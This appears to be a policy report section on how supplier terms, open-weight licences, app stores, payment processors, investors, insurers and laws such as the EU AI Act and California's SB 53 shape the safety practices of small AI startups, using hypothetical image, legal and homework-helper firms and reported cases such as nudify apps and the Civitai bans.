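| Insurer | An application form | Cover | Going without |

### Terms that come with the model

The company starts by renting an image model from OpenAI or Google. Neither would let it offer undressing as a feature. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid intimate content made without consent, and realistic copies of a person that could pass as genuine, unless the person has agreed. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids non-consensual intimate images and anything made for sexual gratification, though Google may allow exceptions, such as for artistic work.

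Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) would also limit who can use the app, because they rule out any app that people under 18 are likely to use. Many teenagers would want to try on clothes, so the company would have to keep them out or rent a model from another supplier. The four people with the homework helper could not use Gemini at all. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* accepts products for minors if they meet extra guidelines. A startup that reads both sets of terms learns what each supplier allows, but finds no agreed view of how to treat children.

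Some of the terms give the startup work to do. Google leaves the developer to choose suitable safety settings and may review an app that loosens them. If the image company adds a style-advice chatbot that runs on Claude, it has to tell users they are talking to an AI. Advice on a patient's treatment would be much harder to offer, because Anthropic requires a qualified person to review each recommendation before the patient relies on it. A startup that can't afford a clinician would have to drop the product. Google's API terms forbid medical advice altogether.

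A supplier can also delay a launch. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use preview models only for testing unless Google permits more. Google has exempted some models, including Gemini 3 Flash. If the best image model were not exempt, a ten-person firm would have to wait to launch a product that used it, and so would follow Google's staged release whether or not it agreed with staged releases.

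OpenAI used to check customers' applications before they went live, and in June 2022 it joined Cohere and AI21 in recommending such reviews to other developers. That October it stopped making customers wait for approval, and on 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. These changes let customers launch faster. OpenAI now relies mainly on monitoring and requires advance approval only in special cases, such as services that give other people direct access to its models.

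Google's *Abuse monitoring* explains that staff may read prompts flagged on its cloud platform, ask the customer about them and suspend the account if the problem continues. Google logs prompts for this purpose only if the customer has no invoiced billing account. Customers who pay by invoice are usually larger businesses, so a ten-person company is more likely to have its prompts logged than a bank is.

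Suppliers' safeguards do not always reach the startup's product either. For *Dangerous by Design* (April 2026), the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project uploaded photos of invented women to popular apps. xAI's chatbot Grok refused to undress them in its own app, but a small app that used Grok to make images produced a topless picture on request. The small app's developer, Masaki Matsushita, said "we had no idea" that Grok would do this, and tightened the settings. Matsushita had apparently passed on a permissive default without deciding that it was acceptable.

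Suppliers rarely publicise suspensions, but one case became public in 2023. The model-sharing site Civitai also let users make pictures with an image generator it rented from OctoML. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML executives had said that some of the images the company was generating for Civitai could count as child pornography. Both companies announced new safeguards, and OctoML then ended the relationship. Civitai evidently coped with losing its supplier, since it was still selling image generation in 2025.

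Suppliers also use their terms to protect their business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. OpenAI gives a safety reason, saying that training on its models' outputs can transfer an ability without the safeguards that went with it. This risk is real, but OpenAI's rule covers models meant as substitutes for its own, however safe they are. A rule designed only for safety would apply to models that lacked safeguards, whether or not they competed with OpenAI.

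### Open weights and their licences

Suppose the supplier's filter keeps refusing ordinary swimwear, which a clothes app needs. The company downloads an open-weight image model and runs it on rented chips. It has lost the supplier's filter, and no supplier can now read its prompts or close its account. (The firm that rents it the chips could still cut it off, as OctoML did to Civitai.)

The model's licence may forbid using it to undress people in images, but the owner would have trouble detecting violations. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking compliance with such licences as "severely lacking". Software that scans code can reveal that a product contains a licensed model, but not what customers do with it. Large organisations may have the staff to investigate, but small ones and academics often can't tell how people are using their models.

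McDuff and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. A watermark in a model's output could help an owner trace a picture back to the model, although the owner would still have to come across the picture and work out who made it. A public forum for complaints might bring more breaches to light. Some developers may instead weaken the model at forbidden tasks before they publish it, which would work without identifying who broke the licence. None of this makes it worthwhile to sue a ten-person company with little money. The licence alone would probably not stop or change the image company's release.

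### Hosting sites

The company might also want to share its work on Hugging Face or Civitai, probably as a LoRA adapter, a small file that changes what a large model draws. Adapters take little time, computing power or expertise to make. A survey in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 items on Civitai, or about 15%, were adapters for reproducing the likeness of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a sharp rise in such models on both sites in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out.

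A host can delete a model's page but not the copies that people have already downloaded. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users organised an archive and put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban may still have done some good. Five thousand is only about 15% of the number in the earlier survey, though this comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods. People surely kept other models privately, but a model that nobody can find by searching does less harm than one that anyone can find and download.

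Hosts could look for harmful models themselves, but names and descriptions are poor evidence. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that often accompany sexual deepfakes and found over 29,000 models. The terms included "undress" but also "realistic" and "young", which would match many harmless models. To be sure, a host would have to run each model or at least look at its sample pictures.

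GitHub can't recall downloaded code either. Hosts matter most to startups that publish what they make. The image company sells an app and can keep its adapter on its own server, so a host's rules would barely affect it.

### App stores

Apple and Google can affect the company much more, because most people install phone apps through their stores. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* state that experts review every app. They forbid overtly sexual material and require an app with user-generated content to have a filter, a way to report offensive material and a way to block abusive users. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires generative apps to prevent forbidden content and to let users report an offensive picture without leaving the app. Its examples of violations include sexual deepfakes made without consent.

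These rules would add a filter and a report button to the image app. If the company still rented its model, Apple would also require a consent screen. Since late 2025, developers have had to tell users and get their permission before sending personal data to another company's AI, as Cult of Mac's *New Apple rules keep apps from sending data to third-party AI* reported. Apple enforces this. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer complained that Apple had repeatedly rejected an app because it didn't explain what data it sent or to whom.

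Apple and Google have been much less effective at keeping out "nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from people in photos. In January 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 64 apps that could do this to pictures of women, 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 in both. The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Apple then said it had removed 28, and Google removed 31. Three months later the group searched the stores for terms such as "nudify" and "face swap" and tested the top ten results. About 40% of the apps it tested in each store could still undress someone, and both stores ran advertisements for some of them.

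Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a separate study in which researchers tested 155 apps that put one person's face on another's body. The researchers could make sexual images with 109 of them. Eric Zeng of Georgetown University, who co-wrote the study, said neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

In May 2026, 55 American civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, accusing them of profiting from abuse, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined them. Both stores take up to 30% of what users spend in apps, so their share of $117 million would be $35 million at most over the lifetime of the apps, a trivial sum for either company. Poor testing seems a likelier explanation than greed, because a reviewer who tries a face-swap app on a holiday photo will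 see nothing wrong with it.

Apple told 9to5Mac that it had proactively rejected and removed many nudify apps. That could well be true, since outside researchers searching the store can find only the apps that got through. The tests show that many apps pass review, but not what proportion Apple stops or how many developers never try.

Developers responded when someone caught them. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company whose dress-up app had produced a nude, released an update with stronger filters the day it answered the researchers' email. Two other apps named in January, DreamFace and RemakeFace, no longer made nudes in April but would still put a woman in a bikini. That arguably still broke Google's rule against apps that degrade people, but the change was apparently enough to keep them in the store. Apple and Google also kept Grok in their stores through the January scandal over users undressing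 women and children with it, although three US senators had asked them to remove it, but a small developer can't safely assume it would get the same leniency.

The image company could avoid the app stores by using a website. In the European Union and Japan, it could also use a rival app marketplace, where Apple applies only some of its guidelines, not including the rule against sexual material. Either way, it would miss customers who look for apps only in the main stores, so it will probably add the filter, although a journalist may be the first person to test it.

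### Payment processors

Civitai's experience suggests that payment companies can be harder to escape than suppliers. The company changed processor in August 2024 to gain options such as PayPal, according to its post *Paddle* (2024). The following spring, payment companies put pressure on it over what people made on the site. It banned depictions of incest and self-harm, among other things, and stopped creators from earning money with likenesses of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

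These changes weren't enough. In May Civitai (2025) told users that it would lose card payments on the 23rd, because some payment companies considered generative AI sites high risk, especially those that allowed adult content. It offered annual memberships before the cutoff and prepared to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers. On 22 May it announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described this as required to continue its talks with new payment partners. It also cited the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed that week.

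The ban covered not only pornography but also family-friendly pictures and even fan art of Indiana Jones, because he has Harrison Ford's face. A company that had set out to protect people from abuse would probably have tried to write a narrower ban. A payment firm earns a small fee on each sale and can't inspect millions of images, so a broad ban is easier for it to check and carries less risk.

Two months later another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornography and celebrity likenesses, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Tensor.Art gave pressure from payment processors as its reason, so this common cause is a better explanation than copying Civitai, which the two sites' rules alone might suggest.

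Payment companies are also under pressure. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others about sellers of sexual deepfakes who displayed the companies' logos on their pages. They demanded that the companies find and remove such sellers, as quoted in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). But processors have not always been consistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* (2023) reported that Stripe, a large processor, turned away sex workers while handling payments for people who made sexual images of others without consent.

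If the image company uses Stripe, it has accepted Stripe's *Unacceptable Risk Policy*, which gives Stripe wide discretion over what counts as too risky and offers appeals only in certain circumstances. A clothes app with a working filter may never have a problem. But if Stripe closed the account, the next processor would probably ask similar questions, because processors all depend on the same few card networks. The processor seems to be the gatekeeper most able to stop sales altogether.

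### Customers, investors and insurers

Suppose a clothing chain wants to put the try-on tool on its own website. Its purchasing department asks for a SOC 2 report on data protection and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The two audits would cost the image company $60,000, and the contract would bring in $100,000 of profit, so the company pays for audits it would have had no reason to get without this customer.

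An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks how it is run, for instance whether it has put someone in charge of AI risks, assessed those risks and kept records. Like the agent makers' compliance documents, the certificate doesn't show whether the app will refuse to undress people in photos. The chain could learn more about this danger by having an employee spend an afternoon uploading photos and asking for nudes. If the chain made passing that test a condition of the contract, the requirement would probably affect the product more than the certificates do.

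Investors can ask questions earlier, before the company has much to lose by changing its plans. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) introduced a list of questions that venture capital firms can add to their usual checks. It was written with two investor networks, one of which includes 500 venture capitalists. The questions cover data, governance, users' trust and dependence on a single model supplier. An investor has a financial reason to worry about supplier dependence, since a startup that loses its only model may fail, but less reason to worry about harm to strangers, such as someone whose photo is turned into a fake nude.

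Investors do not have to use the list or turn down a startup that answers badly, and the Responsible Innovation Labs pledge was similarly loose. Civitai's main backer was Andreessen Horowitz, one of the best-known venture capital firms. 404 Media reported repeatedly that people were using the site to make sexual images of others without consent. When Civitai banned real people's likenesses, it attributed the change to payment companies and new laws. Its investors may have pressed for a ban in private, but if so, they had not secured one earlier.

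Insurers have only recently started writing terms specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began selling cover for losses from faulty AI systems, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. From January 2026, American insurers could add standard exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business liability policies, using wording from the data company Verisk. With such an exclusion, the image company would have to pay for its own defence if a victim sued over a picture.

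Separate cover could reward a safeguard more directly. If an insurer charged $25,000 a year for an app without a filter and $15,000 for one with it, a filter that cost $8,000 a year would pay for itself. But the insurer would rely largely on an application form, and might not discover that the filter didn't work until a claim arrived, after someone had been harmed. The company could also go without insurance, unless the clothing chain insisted on it.

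### When the model disappears

A startup that builds on a lab's model can lose access to it through no fault of its own. After the US government's export-control directive of June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for almost three weeks. Engine, an American advocacy group for startups, complained that the decision had disrupted organizations using them. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* argues that startups have little time and money to invest in tools and need to know that those tools will remain available as they grow. It adds that some observers thought the directive was an overreaction because other models on the market raised the same concerns.

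Engine accepts that the government's security concerns had merit, and objects mainly to how unpredictable the process was. There is a good case for acting quickly if officials suspect that a model can help criminals break into hospitals, because they can reverse a mistaken shutdown but not an attack. Giving startups a month's notice would also give it to attackers. The case for speed is weaker if an equally capable model stays on sale, because attackers can then switch as easily as startups can.

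The disruption was probably modest for most startups, because the models were only days old when they went offline and a firm could presumably return to the model it had used before. A sudden order against a model that thousands of products had relied on for a year would do far more damage.

Open weights offer some protection. In late July the Chinese startup Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Some US officials alleged that Moonshot had extracted its abilities from Anthropic's most powerful model, and their response revived a debate about banning Chinese open models. Hundreds of companies, including startups, wrote letters in response. A ban wouldn't erase the copies that American startups had already downloaded, but a company that hoped to sell to a bank or a clothing chain could hardly keep using them.

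A startup could reasonably conclude from this that it should keep a second supplier ready, but doing so reduces the influence of each supplier's terms. If OpenAI's filter becomes inconvenient, a company that has already connected its app to a more permissive model can switch the same day.

### Does it matter why a startup complies?

In most of these cases, the firm complied without adopting the norm. Civitai was unusually frank about this when it announced its ban. It reminded users that it had often defended the value of likeness models, said "we have to comply", and hoped to bring back versions that had the person's consent. By October, Civitai (2025) was running a separate site that took card payments and focused on tamer content, while it described the main site as "freedom-first". It had split its business to suit the payment companies, but its views seem not to have changed.

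Bizo Mobile is a more doubtful case. Its representative told the researchers that they were right and that "the app should not behave in this way". The company may have believed this all along and never tested for it. It may also have wanted to keep the app in the stores.

Frontier labs' terms carry their rules to the startups that rent their models, but most of the pressure came from elsewhere. The payment companies were responding to prosecutors and new laws, and the app stores mostly acted after researchers and journalists had tested the apps. If the image company ends up with a good filter, a lab's usage policy may be the reason, but it could just as easily be pressure from 47 attorneys general.

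A filter protects the woman in the photo equally well whether its makers believe in it or only want to keep their card payments. Their reason matters when the pressure changes. When the image company moved to open weights, it lost the supplier's refusals and had to decide whether to build its own filter. A founder who thinks it wrong to undress strangers in photos would build one before anyone asked, while one who had only been obeying the supplier would wait to see what Apple's reviewer noticed, and might allow bikini images but not nudes, as DreamFace and RemakeFace apparently did.

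## Can laws and shared tools reach small firms at a cost they can bear?

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban also covers systems that a company sells without reasonable measures to prevent such images. There is no exception for small companies, so the ten-person company with the clothes app has a legal reason to build a filter if it sells in the EU, whatever its founder's views.

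Laws written for the most advanced models rarely affect small firms, because they apply only above a certain amount of computing power or revenue.

### Whom the main laws cover

The AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and those with older models have until 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

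The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, to indicate which models are general-purpose. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples came from academics and non-profits. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

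The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can put a model below that threshold in the same tier if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The American thresholds are higher. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both start at 10²⁶ operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires every developer above that threshold to publish a report when it releases a model, on matters such as intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model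 Disclosure Law* (2025). Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators raised that revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped mandatory audits to answer the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that closely follows California's law. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

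Both states require very large companies to publish a safety framework, as Anthropic began doing voluntarily in 2023. Most of these companies had probably published one already, and the requirement does not extend the practice to startups.

The federal government has tried to override state laws like these. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. The following June, a House Republican and a House Democrat published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.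 Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, though the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

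### Two models with seven billion parameters

To find out which of these laws apply to it, the thirty-person company with the Portuguese legal model can start by estimating its training compute. For a standard language model, this is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

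Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. With 8 trillion tokens, it takes about 3.4 × 10²³.

| Threshold | 2 trillion tokens | 8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model: 10²³ | 16% below | 3.4 times the threshold |
| EU, systemic risk: 10²⁵ | About 1/120 of it | About 1/30 of it |
| California and New York: 10²⁶ | About 1/1,200 of it | About 1/300 of it |

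The smaller model is probably just outside the EU's rules. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in estimates, so the true figure could be as high as 1.09 × 10²³. A model below the threshold is also covered if it is unusually versatile. A company this close to the threshold should keep a record of how it reached its estimate.

The larger model is probably covered. The guidelines exclude narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech, even at 10²⁴ operations, but this model could probably write other kinds of text, such as recipes, as well as legal documents. There are almost certainly not 8 trillion tokens of legal Portuguese in the world, so the company would have had to train on general text. That would weaken any argument that its model does only legal work.

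The American laws apply to models far more expensive to train than those of a company like this. One example in the guidelines uses an Nvidia H100 chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that rate in practice. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the larger model costs about $470,000 to train, while a model at the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million.

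The company's duties in the EU depend partly on how it releases the larger model. If it sells access through an API, it must produce the copyright policy, the training summary and both kinds of documentation. If it publishes the weights for free under an open-source licence, it needs only the policy and the summary. This gives a small developer another reason to release the weights openly, which already saves it the cost of hosting.

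A model loses the exemption if its licence bans commercial use, as the one on the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 does, or requires companies with very large numbers of users to get a separate licence, as Meta's Llama licences do. A developer can still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, as long as the limits are proportionate, so some behavioural-use licences should qualify.

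Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act can also cover models a company never releases. Under the guidelines, this happens when the model is essential to a service the company sells to others.

### Adapting a model or renting one

The eight-person veterinary company could download the larger model and fine-tune it on 100 million tokens of animal records. That would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original. Under the guidelines, a company that adapts a model counts as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The veterinary company would need about 2.7 trillion tokens to reach that level, which is probably more than all the records the world's vets have written. Even then, it would have to document only its own changes, unless the original model was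 in the systemic-risk tier.

California's law would not apply to the company either. It covers those who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The four people with the homework helper don't supply a model, so the duties for general-purpose models fall on the lab whose API they use. The four still have duties for their own product. Since August 2026, they have had to make sure that pupils in the EU know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. If the helper also marks exams, it counts as a high-risk system, and much heavier duties apply from 2 December 2027.

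The wording of the company's advertising could affect whether its helper counts as high-risk. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance treats a product as high-risk if the company presents it as broadly useful without excluding high-risk uses. Stating that schools must not use the helper for grading could therefore save the company's four people a lot of work. It would also reduce risk if schools obeyed it, but the company would have to check whether they did.

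The Act lets small companies use simpler documentation for high-risk systems and gives them priority in regulatory sandboxes, where a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. The 2026 amendment extended these allowances to somewhat larger firms.

The Act also sets lower maximums for small firms for some fines. The maximum for breaking the ban on intimate images is €35 million or 7% of turnover, and a small company faces whichever is lower. For the image company, with a turnover of €2 million, that is €140,000. But developers of general-purpose models face a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The legal company, with the same turnover, could in theory owe €15 million, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

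So far the Commission seems to prefer discussion to fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission expects to use its formal powers only when discussions with a company fail. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began in August, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers in the systemic-risk tier got extra questions, which implies that some developers below that tier got requests too.

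### Laws that apply at any size

General laws may affect a startup's release practice sooner than any of these thresholds. In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required sites that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This applies to a site like Civitai no matter how few people work there. The image company would need a removal process too if it let customers post their pictures in a public gallery.

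Consumer protection law can require testing without mentioning AI. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, a startup that advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The legal company would risk a similar case if it promised American customers that its model never misread a lease.

This kind of enforcement depends on which administration is in power. In 2025 the same agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a small AI writing service, to comply with the new administration's AI policy. A startup that relied on the agency's past cases to judge what it could do would have had to reassess within about a year.

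General laws usually forbid a result and leave the company to decide how to avoid it. They also make it harder to tell whether small firms are copying the frontier labs' norms. If several image apps add filters this winter, the EU's ban is a more likely reason than anything OpenAI or Google has done.

### What free tools leave to pay for

A startup can have a legal duty and still lack the money to carry it out. Free tools lower F, the fixed cost in the inequality for adopting a safeguard.

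The labs provide several free tools. OpenAI lets its API customers check text and images with its moderation model at no charge. Meta has published the weights of Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox were among the backers of a new non-profit, ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which gives away software for finding and reviewing harmful content. Later that year OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies content according to a policy the user writes.

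A tool like this can bring a lab's judgement into a startup's product without anyone at the startup thinking much about it. If the homework company runs every message through OpenAI's filter, it also accepts OpenAI's list of harmful subjects. It could instead give gpt-oss-safeguard its own list, which would suit a children's product better, but someone would need to know what to put on it.

The tool's price is also only part of the cost. Suppose pupils send the homework helper 500,000 messages a month, of which 500 are about something dangerous. A free filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so only 450 of the roughly 5,400 flagged messages are dangerous. If one of the four founders spends 30 seconds reading each flagged message, the work takes 45 hours a month. The filter has lowered F to almost nothing, but R, the cost that grows with use, remains.

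The company could automatically block every flagged message without reading any. That would save the 45 hours, but about 5,000 harmless questions a month would go unanswered, and nobody would notice a pupil who needed help.

Shared tests have a similar limit. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, but a startup still needs someone who can interpret the results.

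Templates can save a small company some of a lawyer's time. Examples include the EU code's form for describing a model, the Commission's template for the summary of training content, METR's example framework, and the licence generator made by McDuff and colleagues.

Governments also offer some direct help. The EU's AI Act Service Desk provides information and support, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. SB 53 set up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. Cheap computing would help the legal company, which might otherwise test only one version of its model when it should test five.

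There is little evidence about how many small firms use these shared tools. Bluesky, a small social network, has adopted Osprey, a ROOST tool for writing rules against abuse, but it is not an AI startup. Nobody has reported how many users of the licence generator worked for companies. Download counts for Llama Guard don't distinguish startups from students. Researchers could learn more by asking a sample of startups which filters they run and then testing their products, as Consumer Reports did with voice cloners.

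### The dispute over exemptions

Many founders think regulation helps their largest competitors. At a June roundtable in New York hosted by Axios, Dmitri Mirakyan, who co-founded the startup Creed, said people were trying to use regulation "to create a wider barrier of entry". Josh Schwartz, who runs Phaselaw, said it was nearly impossible for an organisation to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, sponsored the event, so the audience was sympathetic to such complaints.

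Fixed legal costs, like the cost of safeguards, burden small firms most. A large company might therefore gain from a law it dislikes if the law leads a smaller rival to give up.

The complaint applies to some laws more than others. Schwartz was talking about privacy. California's and New York's frontier laws don't apply to a small team that could never afford 10²⁶ operations, so suspending them would save it nothing. Founders have a better case against the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that these rules demand too much and that the 2026 amendment mostly delayed them.

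Caution by a lab or a government can also hurt startups. Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI told the roundtable that startups should get new models before the public does. The worry was that regulators would give large technology companies early access but not small ones. A staged release that starts with a lab's biggest customers may be sensible for security, since those companies run software that millions of people depend on, but it also gives them a head start on building products.

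Opponents of exemptions argue that the harm a company can cause does not depend on how many people it employs. ElevenLabs had about 40 employees when someone used its product to imitate President Biden. Training compute is no better a measure of this kind of harm. One of the guidelines' examples is an image generator trained with about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the American threshold. People have made fake nudes with models of that size.

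Compute thresholds can also miss abilities that a small model has learned from a large one. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, and the guidelines let the developer leave the compute used to train the stronger model out of its count. A startup could therefore have a very capable model and still report a figure well below 10²⁵.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that frontier laws are meant for catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, and that other laws deal with fake nudes. That is a good reply as long as only the largest models could help with a catastrophe, but it gets weaker as developers get the same abilities from less computing. The Commission seems aware of the problem, since its priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*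 (2026).

Exempting small firms is easier to defend for some duties than for others. A four-person company can reasonably go without a long framework on catastrophic risk, but it should still test its homework helper on questions an unhappy child might ask, because the child faces the same danger whatever the company's size.

The EU's ban on intimate images applies to everyone but requires only reasonable safety measures, and nobody yet knows whether regulators will accept less from a ten-person company than from Google. Free tools may affect what regulators accept. If a free filter takes a day to install and stops most attempts to make such images, a small image company will struggle to argue that it could not afford one.
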